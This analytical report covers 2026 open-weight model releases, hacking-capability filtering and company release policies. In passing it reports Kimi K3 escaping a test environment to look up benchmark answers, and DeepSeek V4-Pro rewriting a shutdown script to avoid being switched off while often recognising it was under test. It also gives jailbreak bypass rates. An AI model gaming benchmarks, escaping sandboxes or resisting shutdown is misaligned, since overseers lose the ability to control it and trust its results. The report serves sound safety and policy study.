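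Z.ai's register of flaws suggests what such a volunteer might find. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the flaws affected operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, among other things. But someone has to check a suspected flaw before anyone can repair it. Noze cites an earlier experiment by the creators of the CyberGym test, in which AI systems made programs crash 759 times. People checked the crashes by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, about one for every 84 crashes.

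Repairs take time as well. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI is making old flaws cheaper to find and exploit but has not sped up defence in the same way. Software makers have to test each repair, and then every user has to install it. Yang thought the imbalance might be temporary, because AI could eventually install repairs automatically without interrupting a website. Ament and colleagues suggested changes that software makers could adopt sooner, such as keeping repairs secret until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster.

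Lambert is more favourable to open models and thinks they provide a balance between attack and defence. That could prove right, but much of the benefit to defenders did not depend on releasing the weights, because Z.ai's subscribers could use GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it. Downloading the model also gives defenders privacy and independence from a supplier that might block their work. Attackers get the same benefits and probably value them more, because they have more reason to worry that a supplier will report them to the police.

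### How much nine weeks can reveal

So soon after the release, the record could test predictions of a large increase in break-ins better than predictions of a small one. Suppose serious break-ins had averaged 25 a month before the release and varied only by chance. Most months would then fall within about five of that average. If GLM-5.3 raised the average to 30, the increase would be about the size of the ordinary variation, and detecting it with reasonable confidence would take roughly four months of counts. If the model doubled the average to 50, the increase would be obvious in the first month.

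The lack of an obvious jump in September therefore counts against the most dramatic forecasts, but it is very little evidence for or against the steady acceleration that both Lambert and Saxe thought possible. Real attacks also come in clusters, because many criminals exploit the same flaw at once, so a gradual rise would take longer to detect than in the example. October looked worse than September, but picking out a month because it was bad biases the sample.

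Victims also tend to discover break-ins late. The attackers who tampered with AOMEI's updates started in April, and the case was still news in October. With a similar delay, a break-in that began with GLM-5.3 in September would be discovered around March 2027, and even then investigators might not be able to tell which model the attacker used.

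## Kimi K3.1 Pro and releasing a model with its hacking ability reduced

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, in the week when people began to speak of Black October. It tried to make the model worse at hacking before publishing it, whereas Z.ai had responded to GLM-5.3's hacking ability by delaying the weights for two weeks. Few people who expected open release to stop had considered Moonshot's approach, although Greenblatt had suggested something similar for virology. By Moonshot's own figures, the published model was still far better at hacking than the one before.

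### What Moonshot removed and what it kept

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, which is the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. Much of the added training was reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. As Moonshot added more training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

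Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this improvement to security material scattered through its mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between the main body of training and the final stages, and uses more selective text. Moonshot removed security material from both stages and kept general coding tasks, including writing and debugging programs. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, describes the company as having cut part of the relevant material, so some may have remained.

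The filtering also came late in training. K3.1 Pro started as Kimi K3 and probably still contains whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its main training text. Moonshot limited what the model learned next, which is easier than removing what it had already learned.

### Moonshot's own test

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. The tasks reproduce real, recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. For each task the model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and must take control of the program in an isolated environment. It has three attempts and no strict time limit. Moonshot trained two versions of K3.1 Pro to the same recipe, one with the security material and one without it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking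 skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points. Moonshot's other changes since Kimi K3 raised it by 57.2 points, so filtering undid about a sixth of that gain. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

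Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, filtering reduced the score by two tasks. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the true effect might be close to zero or well above 9.5 points. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be chance.

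An attacker could also make up for the filtering by trying more often. If all the tasks are equally hard and each attempt is independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt solves a share 1 − (1 − p)³ of the tasks in three attempts. Under these assumptions, the filtered version succeeds on about 42% of attempts and the unfiltered version on 54%. The filtered version would then solve 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solves in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but nobody limits how many an attacker can make on a private machine.

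Each task in Moonshot's test comes with a known flaw and a hint, so, as Antipov points out, a score of 81% does not mean that the model could break into eight out of ten programs. Kimi K3's results suggest that this help matters a great deal. K3 ran code of its choice in a third of Moonshot's tasks, but never did so when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench. Moonshot's tasks are probably easier, so K3.1 Pro's 81% is not comparable with GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score. Moonshot has not published its test, so outsiders cannot run it on other models or check the score Moonshot gave DeepSeek's model.

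### The two aims

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it intends not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also wants the hacking ability available in open models to rise gradually. It argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

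Despite the word "absolute", the aim of staying behind the frontier is a relative rule, because the frontier moves as the world's best models improve. To show that K3.1 Pro was within the limit, Moonshot said that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If that became the rule, open models could be as dangerous as the closed models sold three months earlier, with no fixed upper limit.

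Three months is also shorter than open models' existing lag behind closed models. In October, Epoch AI put that lag at six to seven months in hacking, so a three-month rule would have let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3. Moonshot gave the figure as a description of this model and did not promise to keep to it. The comparison also doesn't account for closed models' safeguards, and it wouldn't have for GLM-5.3 either.

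Filtering could have made a difference if Moonshot had compared K3.1 Pro only with other open models. The unfiltered version scored higher than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and would have set a record for open models on this test, while the released version scored lower than V4.1-Flash. A developer concerned about marginal risk could reasonably care about that difference. But if the test has 21 tasks, each version's score was only one task away from V4.1-Flash's.

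A rise from 33.3% to 81.0% in a little over three months is harder to reconcile with the aim of gradual progress. It looks gradual only if one counts the models that other developers published in between.

Still, Moonshot was not trying to reduce the score to zero. It considers some hacking ability useful in open models, and stricter filtering would also have taken more away from defenders. If Moonshot made a mistake, it was in how much ability it thought safe to publish, and it gave no figure for that amount.

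Other pressures may have influenced the decision. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the launch of K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. The draft rules were still open for public comment, and Moonshot had probably begun the filtered training before China published them.

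### The weights and what outsiders have found

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face at about the time it had promised, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November. The model is near the frontier, at least in programming. Moonshot reported that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

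K3.1 Pro ranks lower on Agent Arena, which judges models by how real working sessions with users go, including whether people confirm that a task is finished or complain. After more than 17,500 sessions, it ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). It also did better than Kimi K3, so the filtering does not seem to have made the model worse at ordinary work. Few people can run it at home, because even a heavily compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes.

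Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested the model's refusals within days. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. Filtering is supposed to help in this situation because a bypass cannot make a model use an ability it lacks. But FAR.AI measured the model's compliance rather than its hacking ability. A month after the release, no outside group seems to have published a measurement of how well K3.1 Pro can hack, so the only evidence that Moonshot reduced this ability comes from Moonshot itself.

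Moonshot also does not appear to have tried malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That would show whether further training can restore the lost points. Training only for hacking might even raise the score above the 90.5% that Moonshot reached by training on a general mixture of tasks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest attempt so far to release a model with its hacking ability reduced. It doesn't yet count as an example of such a release, because its hacking score was close to that of its nearest open-weight rival.

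### Whether removed abilities stay removed

Researchers measure a safeguard's tamper resistance by how many steps of fine-tuning it withstands before the dangerous ability returns. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, using a small batch of examples. Trained refusals disappear within a few steps.

A 2024 method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, does better. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly fine-tunes the model, and the method adjusts the weights so that these attacks fail. On a model with eight billion parameters, TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat it.

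O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much more success in *Deep Ignorance* because they left the dangerous material out of training. They trained models with about seven billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without hazardous biology. Their filter flagged documents using a list of telltale terms, and a small language model then decided which to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

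The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests and much worse on questions related to biological threats. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. They could still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplied.

These results are weak evidence about K3.1 Pro, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot started with a model that could already hack. Even for biology, the protection is cheap to undo in a small model, because fine-tuning seven billion parameters on 300 million tokens costs a few hundred dollars at most.

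A filter in a larger model should cost more to undo, but nobody knows how much more. A simple estimate is C = C₀(N/N₀)ᵏ, where C and C₀ are the costs for models of size N and N₀, and k sets how quickly the cost grows with size. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, roughly 15 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If C₀ is $200, undoing that kind of filter in a model like K3.1 Pro would cost about $3,000 if k is 1 and $44,000 if k is 2. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which would push k below 1.

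Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. It also worked better as the models grew, which offers some hope for filtering at larger scales. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. That figure measures how much knowledge the filter keeps out, though, and putting the knowledge back might take much less effort. Their models were also far smaller than K3.1 Pro.

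Any filter gets cheaper to undo over time, because training gets cheaper. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year, while hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, which together make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year. If fine-tuning follows the same trend, a filter must cost about $740,000 to undo today if it is still to cost more than $10,000 to undo in three years. AI agents that can do the engineering will also reduce the skill that tampering requires. So a filter can at best give defenders some years to prepare, and a developer that relies on one should have an idea of what defenders will do with that time.

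### Why biology may be easier to filter than hacking

Dangerous biology is a fairly narrow body of facts and laboratory experience. Much of it has a distinctive vocabulary, so a filter can find it, and a model without it can still write programs or explain a blood test. Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. Finding a flaw takes the same careful reading of code whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it, and building an exploit is largely patient debugging. Removing everything useful for hacking would make a model worse at programming, which is a large part of what Moonshot sells.

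Moonshot's test supports this account. The released model scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3 even though Moonshot had removed security material from both stages. Some of that material may have remained, but general skill at coding and long tasks probably produced most of the gain. Z.ai also found that GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits grew faster than it expected. Thinking Machines is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general ones, and hacking looks like the hardest to separate.

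Missing knowledge also hinders hacking less than it hinders laboratory work. A model attacking a program can often read the source code as it works, so it needs skill more than remembered facts. A model helping someone in a laboratory may need to know why a procedure fails, which often nobody has written down. Lost hacking ability should also be easier to restore than lost ability in biology, because a computer can check within minutes whether an exploit works, which gives an attacker an automatic reward for reinforcement learning. Checking advice about growing a virus takes a laboratory and days or weeks of work.

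Filtering out biology data can still fail if the developer removes too little of it, which may be why OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data made so little difference. OpenAI roughly halved several datasets, and halving a dataset leaves most facts in it. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of removal, all ten are removed only about once in 1,000 times. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was instead designed to remove every document it could identify as dangerous.

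Moonshot therefore chose to filter the subject where filtering is least likely to work. It does not appear to have filtered biology, although Kimi K3 had the best score of any open model on two of the four SecureBio tests that Reflection AI ran.

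## Written release rules at Thinking Machines and DeepSeek

Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, which also intend to keep publishing weights, wrote general conditions for withholding them, whereas Z.ai and Moonshot each reacted to hacking ability they had found in one model. Thinking Machines, an American company, wrote its conditions in July 2026, and DeepSeek followed on 3 December. Both companies first compare a new model with those already available, so a model of any given strength becomes easier to publish as competitors release better ones.

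### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* soon after releasing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company favours open models because it doesn't want the skill of training AI to be concentrated in a few laboratories, and because outsiders can inspect and change the choices built into published weights. But it cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example of what attackers might get, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe.

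Before releasing a model, Thinking Machines assesses its safety by testing which harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. It also assesses whether the ecosystem is ready, that is, the organisations and researchers who would have to cope with the model once it was public. They are better prepared if they can repair their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI to strengthen defences on a large scale.

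Thinking Machines expects that some models it holds back will become less risky as defences improve, and that it may then publish their weights. So it treats withholding weights as a decision to review later, whereas most forecasters had imagined a permanent halt.

Defenders need to work with capable models in order to prepare for them, but everyone who gets access is another person who might misuse it. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages:

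- Selected defenders use the model through the company's service, so that they can find and repair weaknesses first.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build protective tools, while the company keeps the weights.
- Vetted safety researchers study its internals.
- The public uses it through a service that the company monitors for misuse.
- The company publishes the weights.

Fine-tuning on a company's machines lets users do more harm than ordinary access does, but the company can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker, so it benefits if customers accept hosted fine-tuning as a substitute for weights.

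Thinking Machines says these stages need not end in publication, and that at each one it intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A month later, Z.ai also gave access to GLM-5.3 in stages, but it announced the length of the delay at the start. Thinking Machines avoids that mistake in principle, though it hasn't yet said what evidence would make it stop.

### How Inkling passed

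Because neither Inkling model was among the most capable in the world, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company calls it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also considered whether a harmful ability could become easier to use because the models handle images and sound, are easy to customise, or are accessible.

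These additions are sensible because a model might do no better than its rivals on written questions and still help more people, for instance because it can interpret a photograph of an experiment or run on cheaper hardware. Williams and colleagues had made a similar objection to comparing models only by how dangerous they are.

Thinking Machines tested the models in three ways. Its own staff tested knowledge of weapons and hacking, whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and how they responded to a wide range of harmful requests, in 17 languages for some tests. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

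| Organisation | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm and risks to children |
| FAR.AI | Weapons and hacking ability |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The altered models performed about as well as existing open-weight models and provided no new uplift.

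Thinking Machines describes using this fine-tuning only to remove refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss further in biology and hacking. That extra training added little to gpt-oss's scores, so leaving it out may not have mattered much. But Thinking Machines calls its study a test of worst-case capabilities, and a well-funded attacker might do more than remove refusals.

Outside test results fit the conclusion that Inkling added little to existing danger. In Reflection AI's virology comparison, a version of Inkling scored just below GLM-5.2, which was already public, though both did far better than the experts. A rule against releasing any model that reached expert level on that test, regardless of what was already public, would have kept Inkling private.

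The extra considerations, accessibility and readiness, seem to have made little difference to the decision. On accessibility, Thinking Machines reasoned that Inkling did not meaningfully broaden access to dangerous abilities because people could already download models that were as strong or stronger. On readiness, it reasoned that defenders were already dealing with such models. Both arguments rely on the comparison with existing open models, which the company had called insufficient by itself. Defenders may also be dealing with those models unsuccessfully, so their exposure does not show that they are ready.

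Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not written a complete release standard. It has not settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause a release or how to measure readiness. It expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier, and promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. Until that framework exists, its rules allow it to withhold a model but do not require it to withhold any particular one.

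### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek's rules are much more specific. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the 12-page summary that the company posted on its website. DeepSeek begins by promising to keep publishing weights, which it says speeds up research and lets outsiders check how a model behaves and users keep their data on their own machines.

It then names four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions have large effects. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek's loss-of-control category includes models that copy or improve themselves, seek power, or resist changes to their goals.

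In each area, DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) uses deception to illustrate the difference between ability and tendency, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. That distinction is useful for a model that DeepSeek runs itself, but it offers less reassurance about published weights, because anyone who fine-tunes the model can change its tendencies.

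DeepSeek approves its hosted service and the publication of weights separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model safe enough to offer through DeepSeek's website does not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek will switch off the service's filters to test every model it plans to publish.

Testing the model with its filters off is closer to what an attacker would have than testing the guarded service. But it leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and an attacker can remove those too. DeepSeek does not appear to require testing with malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss and Meta has since added to its own policy.

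DeepSeek next assigns the model a tier in each area of risk by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. It ignores overall rankings, so a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking gets a high tier for hacking.

| Tier | Ability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
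| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that leaves a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of danger that a release must not reach. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek bases its five red lines on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework defines red lines by where a model is deployed, who might cause the harm and what the model would enable them to do. DeepSeek may publish the weights of an L3 model only if it shows that the risk remaining after its precautions is safely below the line and records that margin internally.

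If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous ability instead of abandoning the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Antipov (2026) notes in *Даже DeepSeek испугалась собственных нейросетей. Самые мощные могут больше не увидеть свет* that DeepSeek could also offer the model only through its own chat service or programming interface.

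The policy combines a relative rule with an absolute one. The comparison with other models determines how closely DeepSeek examines a release, and the red lines are meant to determine whether it may go ahead. The weak point is L1, which does not require a red-line analysis. If the best open-weight model were already over a red line, DeepSeek could build a slightly weaker model that was also over the line, put it in L1, and publish it after an ordinary assessment.

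DeepSeek has one possible protection against this. 程 reports that when DeepSeek estimates a risk, it records both how much the release would add to existing danger and its cumulative contribution. Many small increases should show up in the cumulative figure even if each looks harmless alone. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it classified ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. For DeepSeek, the protection would work only if a large cumulative figure could stop an L1 release, and the tier has no explicit condition for this.

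### Placing GLM-5.3 in the tiers

If DeepSeek had built GLM-5.3 and applied these rules in August 2026, the model's level would have depended heavily on which hacking test was used. The model would have been in L1 if it scored below the best open-weight model already available, in L2 if it matched or beat that model but scored below the best closed model, and in L3 if it matched or beat the best closed model.

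GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison. That result would put it in L3, where DeepSeek could publish a model only after documenting a safety margin. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for the closed models, which would put it in L2. Epoch AI's estimate that it was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking would also put it in L2.

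DeepSeek sets a tier for each area of risk, but an area as broad as hacking has many tests, and they can produce different tiers. A company that wanted to publish could justify using ExploitBench, since it is the better guide to what an attacker could do. A cautious company would use the highest tier that any credible test produced.

Chance can also determine a model's tier. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym was so small that repeating the test could have moved it from L3 to L2. A rule with a sharp boundary needs a way to handle results this close, such as treating a model as L3 whenever its score is within the margin of error of the boundary.

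A model can meet the definitions of two tiers at once. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the best open-weight score on CyberGym in that comparison was higher than the best closed score. A new model scoring 84.0% would have been below the best open-weight model, which meets the definition of L1, and above the best closed model, which meets the definition of L3. DeepSeek would presumably apply the stricter tier, but the definitions do not determine which one applies.

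Other companies' releases also raise the limits. Suppose a DeepSeek model scored 50% on ExploitBench. On 27 August, the day before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the best open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison scored 32.2%, so the DeepSeek model would have been in L2. By 29 August the best one scored 54.4%, so the same model would have been in L1. DeepSeek would no longer have needed a red-line analysis or its committee's approval, although the model would have been just as dangerous.

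The limit for L3 rises in the same way. A hypothetical model scoring 60% would have beaten Mythos Preview, the leading closed model at hacking in April, which scored 57.2% in CAISI's tests. By August, with closed models at 78.0%, it would have dropped from L3 to L2. If DeepSeek had withheld the weights in April because of that tier, it could have reconsidered four months later without making the model any safer. Thinking Machines would also reconsider, but it would ask whether defenders had used those months to prepare.

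A pause in the improvement of closed models, by contrast, would bring DeepSeek to L3 sooner if its own models kept improving. DeepSeek's rules are therefore strictest when the leading closed developers are cautious rather than racing. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

Moonshot's aim of keeping Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the closed frontier has a similar weakness. It would keep a model out of L3, but DeepSeek also requires a red-line analysis for models in L2.

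### What Concordia AI found in V4-Pro

DeepSeek had an outside evaluation a week before it published the policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the version of V4-Pro that DeepSeek launched on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee agreed in advance. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

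Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 tests in the evaluation's 84-page report: 16 of what the model could do, 13 of how it tended to behave and 7 of how well its safeguards resisted attack. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

V4-Pro's dangerous abilities in hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. Under DeepSeek's later policy, those results would put it in L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could have published it after an ordinary assessment.

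The detailed findings are less reassuring than the tier, and a model weaker than GLM-5.3 can still do harm. This model could help users find and exploit software flaws, although it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It also beat human scores on some biology tests and might make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.

Its safeguards were also fragile. When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External safeguards raised the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With these external safeguards, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

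The result that drew the most attention concerned loss of control. The model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases when tested without external safeguards, and in 12% with them. This difference is a good argument for DeepSeek's decision to approve its service and its weights separately, because the same model can be acceptable in one setting and not in the other.

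These percentages are uncertain because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, particularly in the tests of shutdown resistance. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may play along with a scenario it takes to be fictional. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results. It found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods.

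The shutdown result also shows a gap in the tiers, which depend on how capable a model is relative to competing models. A model that often resisted being switched off but was not especially good at it would still be in L1. The ordinary assessment is supposed to consider such tendencies, but they would not require a red-line analysis.

Concordia AI tested V4-Pro only through an API and did not examine or retrain the weights. Its results without external safeguards therefore do not show how dangerous someone could make the published model. The results also came more than three months after the model's launch. DeepSeek now promises to finish its assessments before a release and include the main results and its reasons in the model card.

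V4-Pro was not DeepSeek's most worrying model for hacking either. On Moonshot's internal test of exploit building, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had outscored even the released Kimi K3.1 Pro. If DeepSeek had used that test to set the tier, V4.1-Flash could well have been in L2 or higher. Evaluating that model would show more about how the new policy would work in a difficult case.

### Who checks DeepSeek's decisions

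DeepSeek has made a new ethics committee responsible for the policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that release them, which should make it harder for people working to a launch date to influence test results.

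The committee's members work for the company whose releases they approve, and some come from teams that want products to launch. 刘 doubts that AI companies will strictly enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek attracts users and developers by publishing strong models, so withholding its best one would make it harder to attract them.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the committee had been strict. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. The model card will contain a summary, but readers cannot check a margin without knowing where the red line is and how DeepSeek measured the distance to it. METR had a similar complaint about OpenAI's threshold for gpt-oss. 程 also asks how anyone can quantify the margin, and considers this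 a problem for the whole industry.

On 4 December, a day after DeepSeek published the document, 观察者网 noticed that the file had disappeared from the company's website. By then people were arguing online about whether DeepSeek was preparing to abandon open weights. On 5 December Antipov described and linked to a 14-page version on DeepSeek's servers, which may be a revision or a translation. It has the same three tiers and still requires a sufficient safety margin for L3. Companies can revise their safety policies, as Meta did the day before it launched Muse Spark, but a release rule constrains a company only weakly if the company can take it down overnight.

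The clearest sign that the policy had changed a decision would be DeepSeek offering a strong model through its own service without releasing the weights. But DeepSeek might also do this for commercial reasons. It publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets other companies sell access to the same model, and keeping the weights private would prevent that competition. To show that danger was the reason, DeepSeek would have to publish the model's tier and enough of the analysis for others to check it.

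## Why governments have not ended open release

DeepSeek can change its release policy at any time, so the policy restrains it less than a law would. Scott Alexander expected governments to ban open weights after a damaging attack, and Lambert expected the United States to block the next strong open model by January 2027. The US and China both considered restrictions in 2026, but neither is known to have stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights.

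### The American decision to wait

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report considered whether the government should restrict the weights of powerful models, keep monitoring them and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. It recommended the second option and advised against restrictions "at this time".

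NTIA advised the government to collect evidence about open models, evaluate it, and act on the results, restricting access if necessary. It admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and much of its advice was about building the capacity to do so.

NTIA would have changed its view if monitoring had shown that newer models posed risks serious enough to justify limiting access to their weights. It described its guidance as high-level, so officials still had to decide how serious a risk had to be, and whether a dangerous capability was enough or harm had to occur first.

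In 2024 Meta found that Llama 3.1 gave people no significant help with hacking or with planning biological attacks. Evidence of dangerous ability has appeared since then. In Anthropic's tests in 2026, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The best open models also score more than twice as high as experts on virology questions.

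Evidence of harm from open models is much weaker than evidence of dangerous capabilities. By the end of October nobody had publicly traced a major attack to GLM-5.3, and no trial has shown that a novice with an open model can make a biological weapon. An official who required proof of harm could still give the same advice as in 2024, but that advice would be hard to defend if dangerous capability were considered enough.

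The US government has made more progress on assessing open models than on acting on the results. CAISI now assesses the strongest open models within weeks, and it assessed Kimi K3 before the weights were public. But the review system the government set up in 2026 does not require anyone to act on such results, and it excludes open models.

### A voluntary review of closed models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that asks developers to submit certain leading models to federal agencies 30 days before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but withdrew it because he feared it would "get in the way of" American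 competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define the term (Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*). It gave agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide what level of ability makes a model covered (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The National Security Agency runs the tests.

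The White House showed the resulting framework to the main AI companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on American media, says the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. It says American open-weight models are excluded, although they might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understood the exclusion to apply to Chinese open models too.

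Most open models would probably escape the review even without the exclusion, because the review requires state-of-the-art ability, which is judged against the best current models. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in hacking. A model can therefore be dangerous enough to worry its own developer and still be too weak to qualify for review. Z.ai would also have had trouble fitting the review into its schedule, since it announced GLM-5.3 only 14 days before publishing the weights.

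Companies may decline to take part, but MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only because a company that refused could face export controls or some other intervention. He attributes the exclusion of open models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, against possible US restrictions on Chinese open models. By his account, officials had suggested such restrictions in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. A ban on those grounds would not have confirmed the forecast that danger would end open release.

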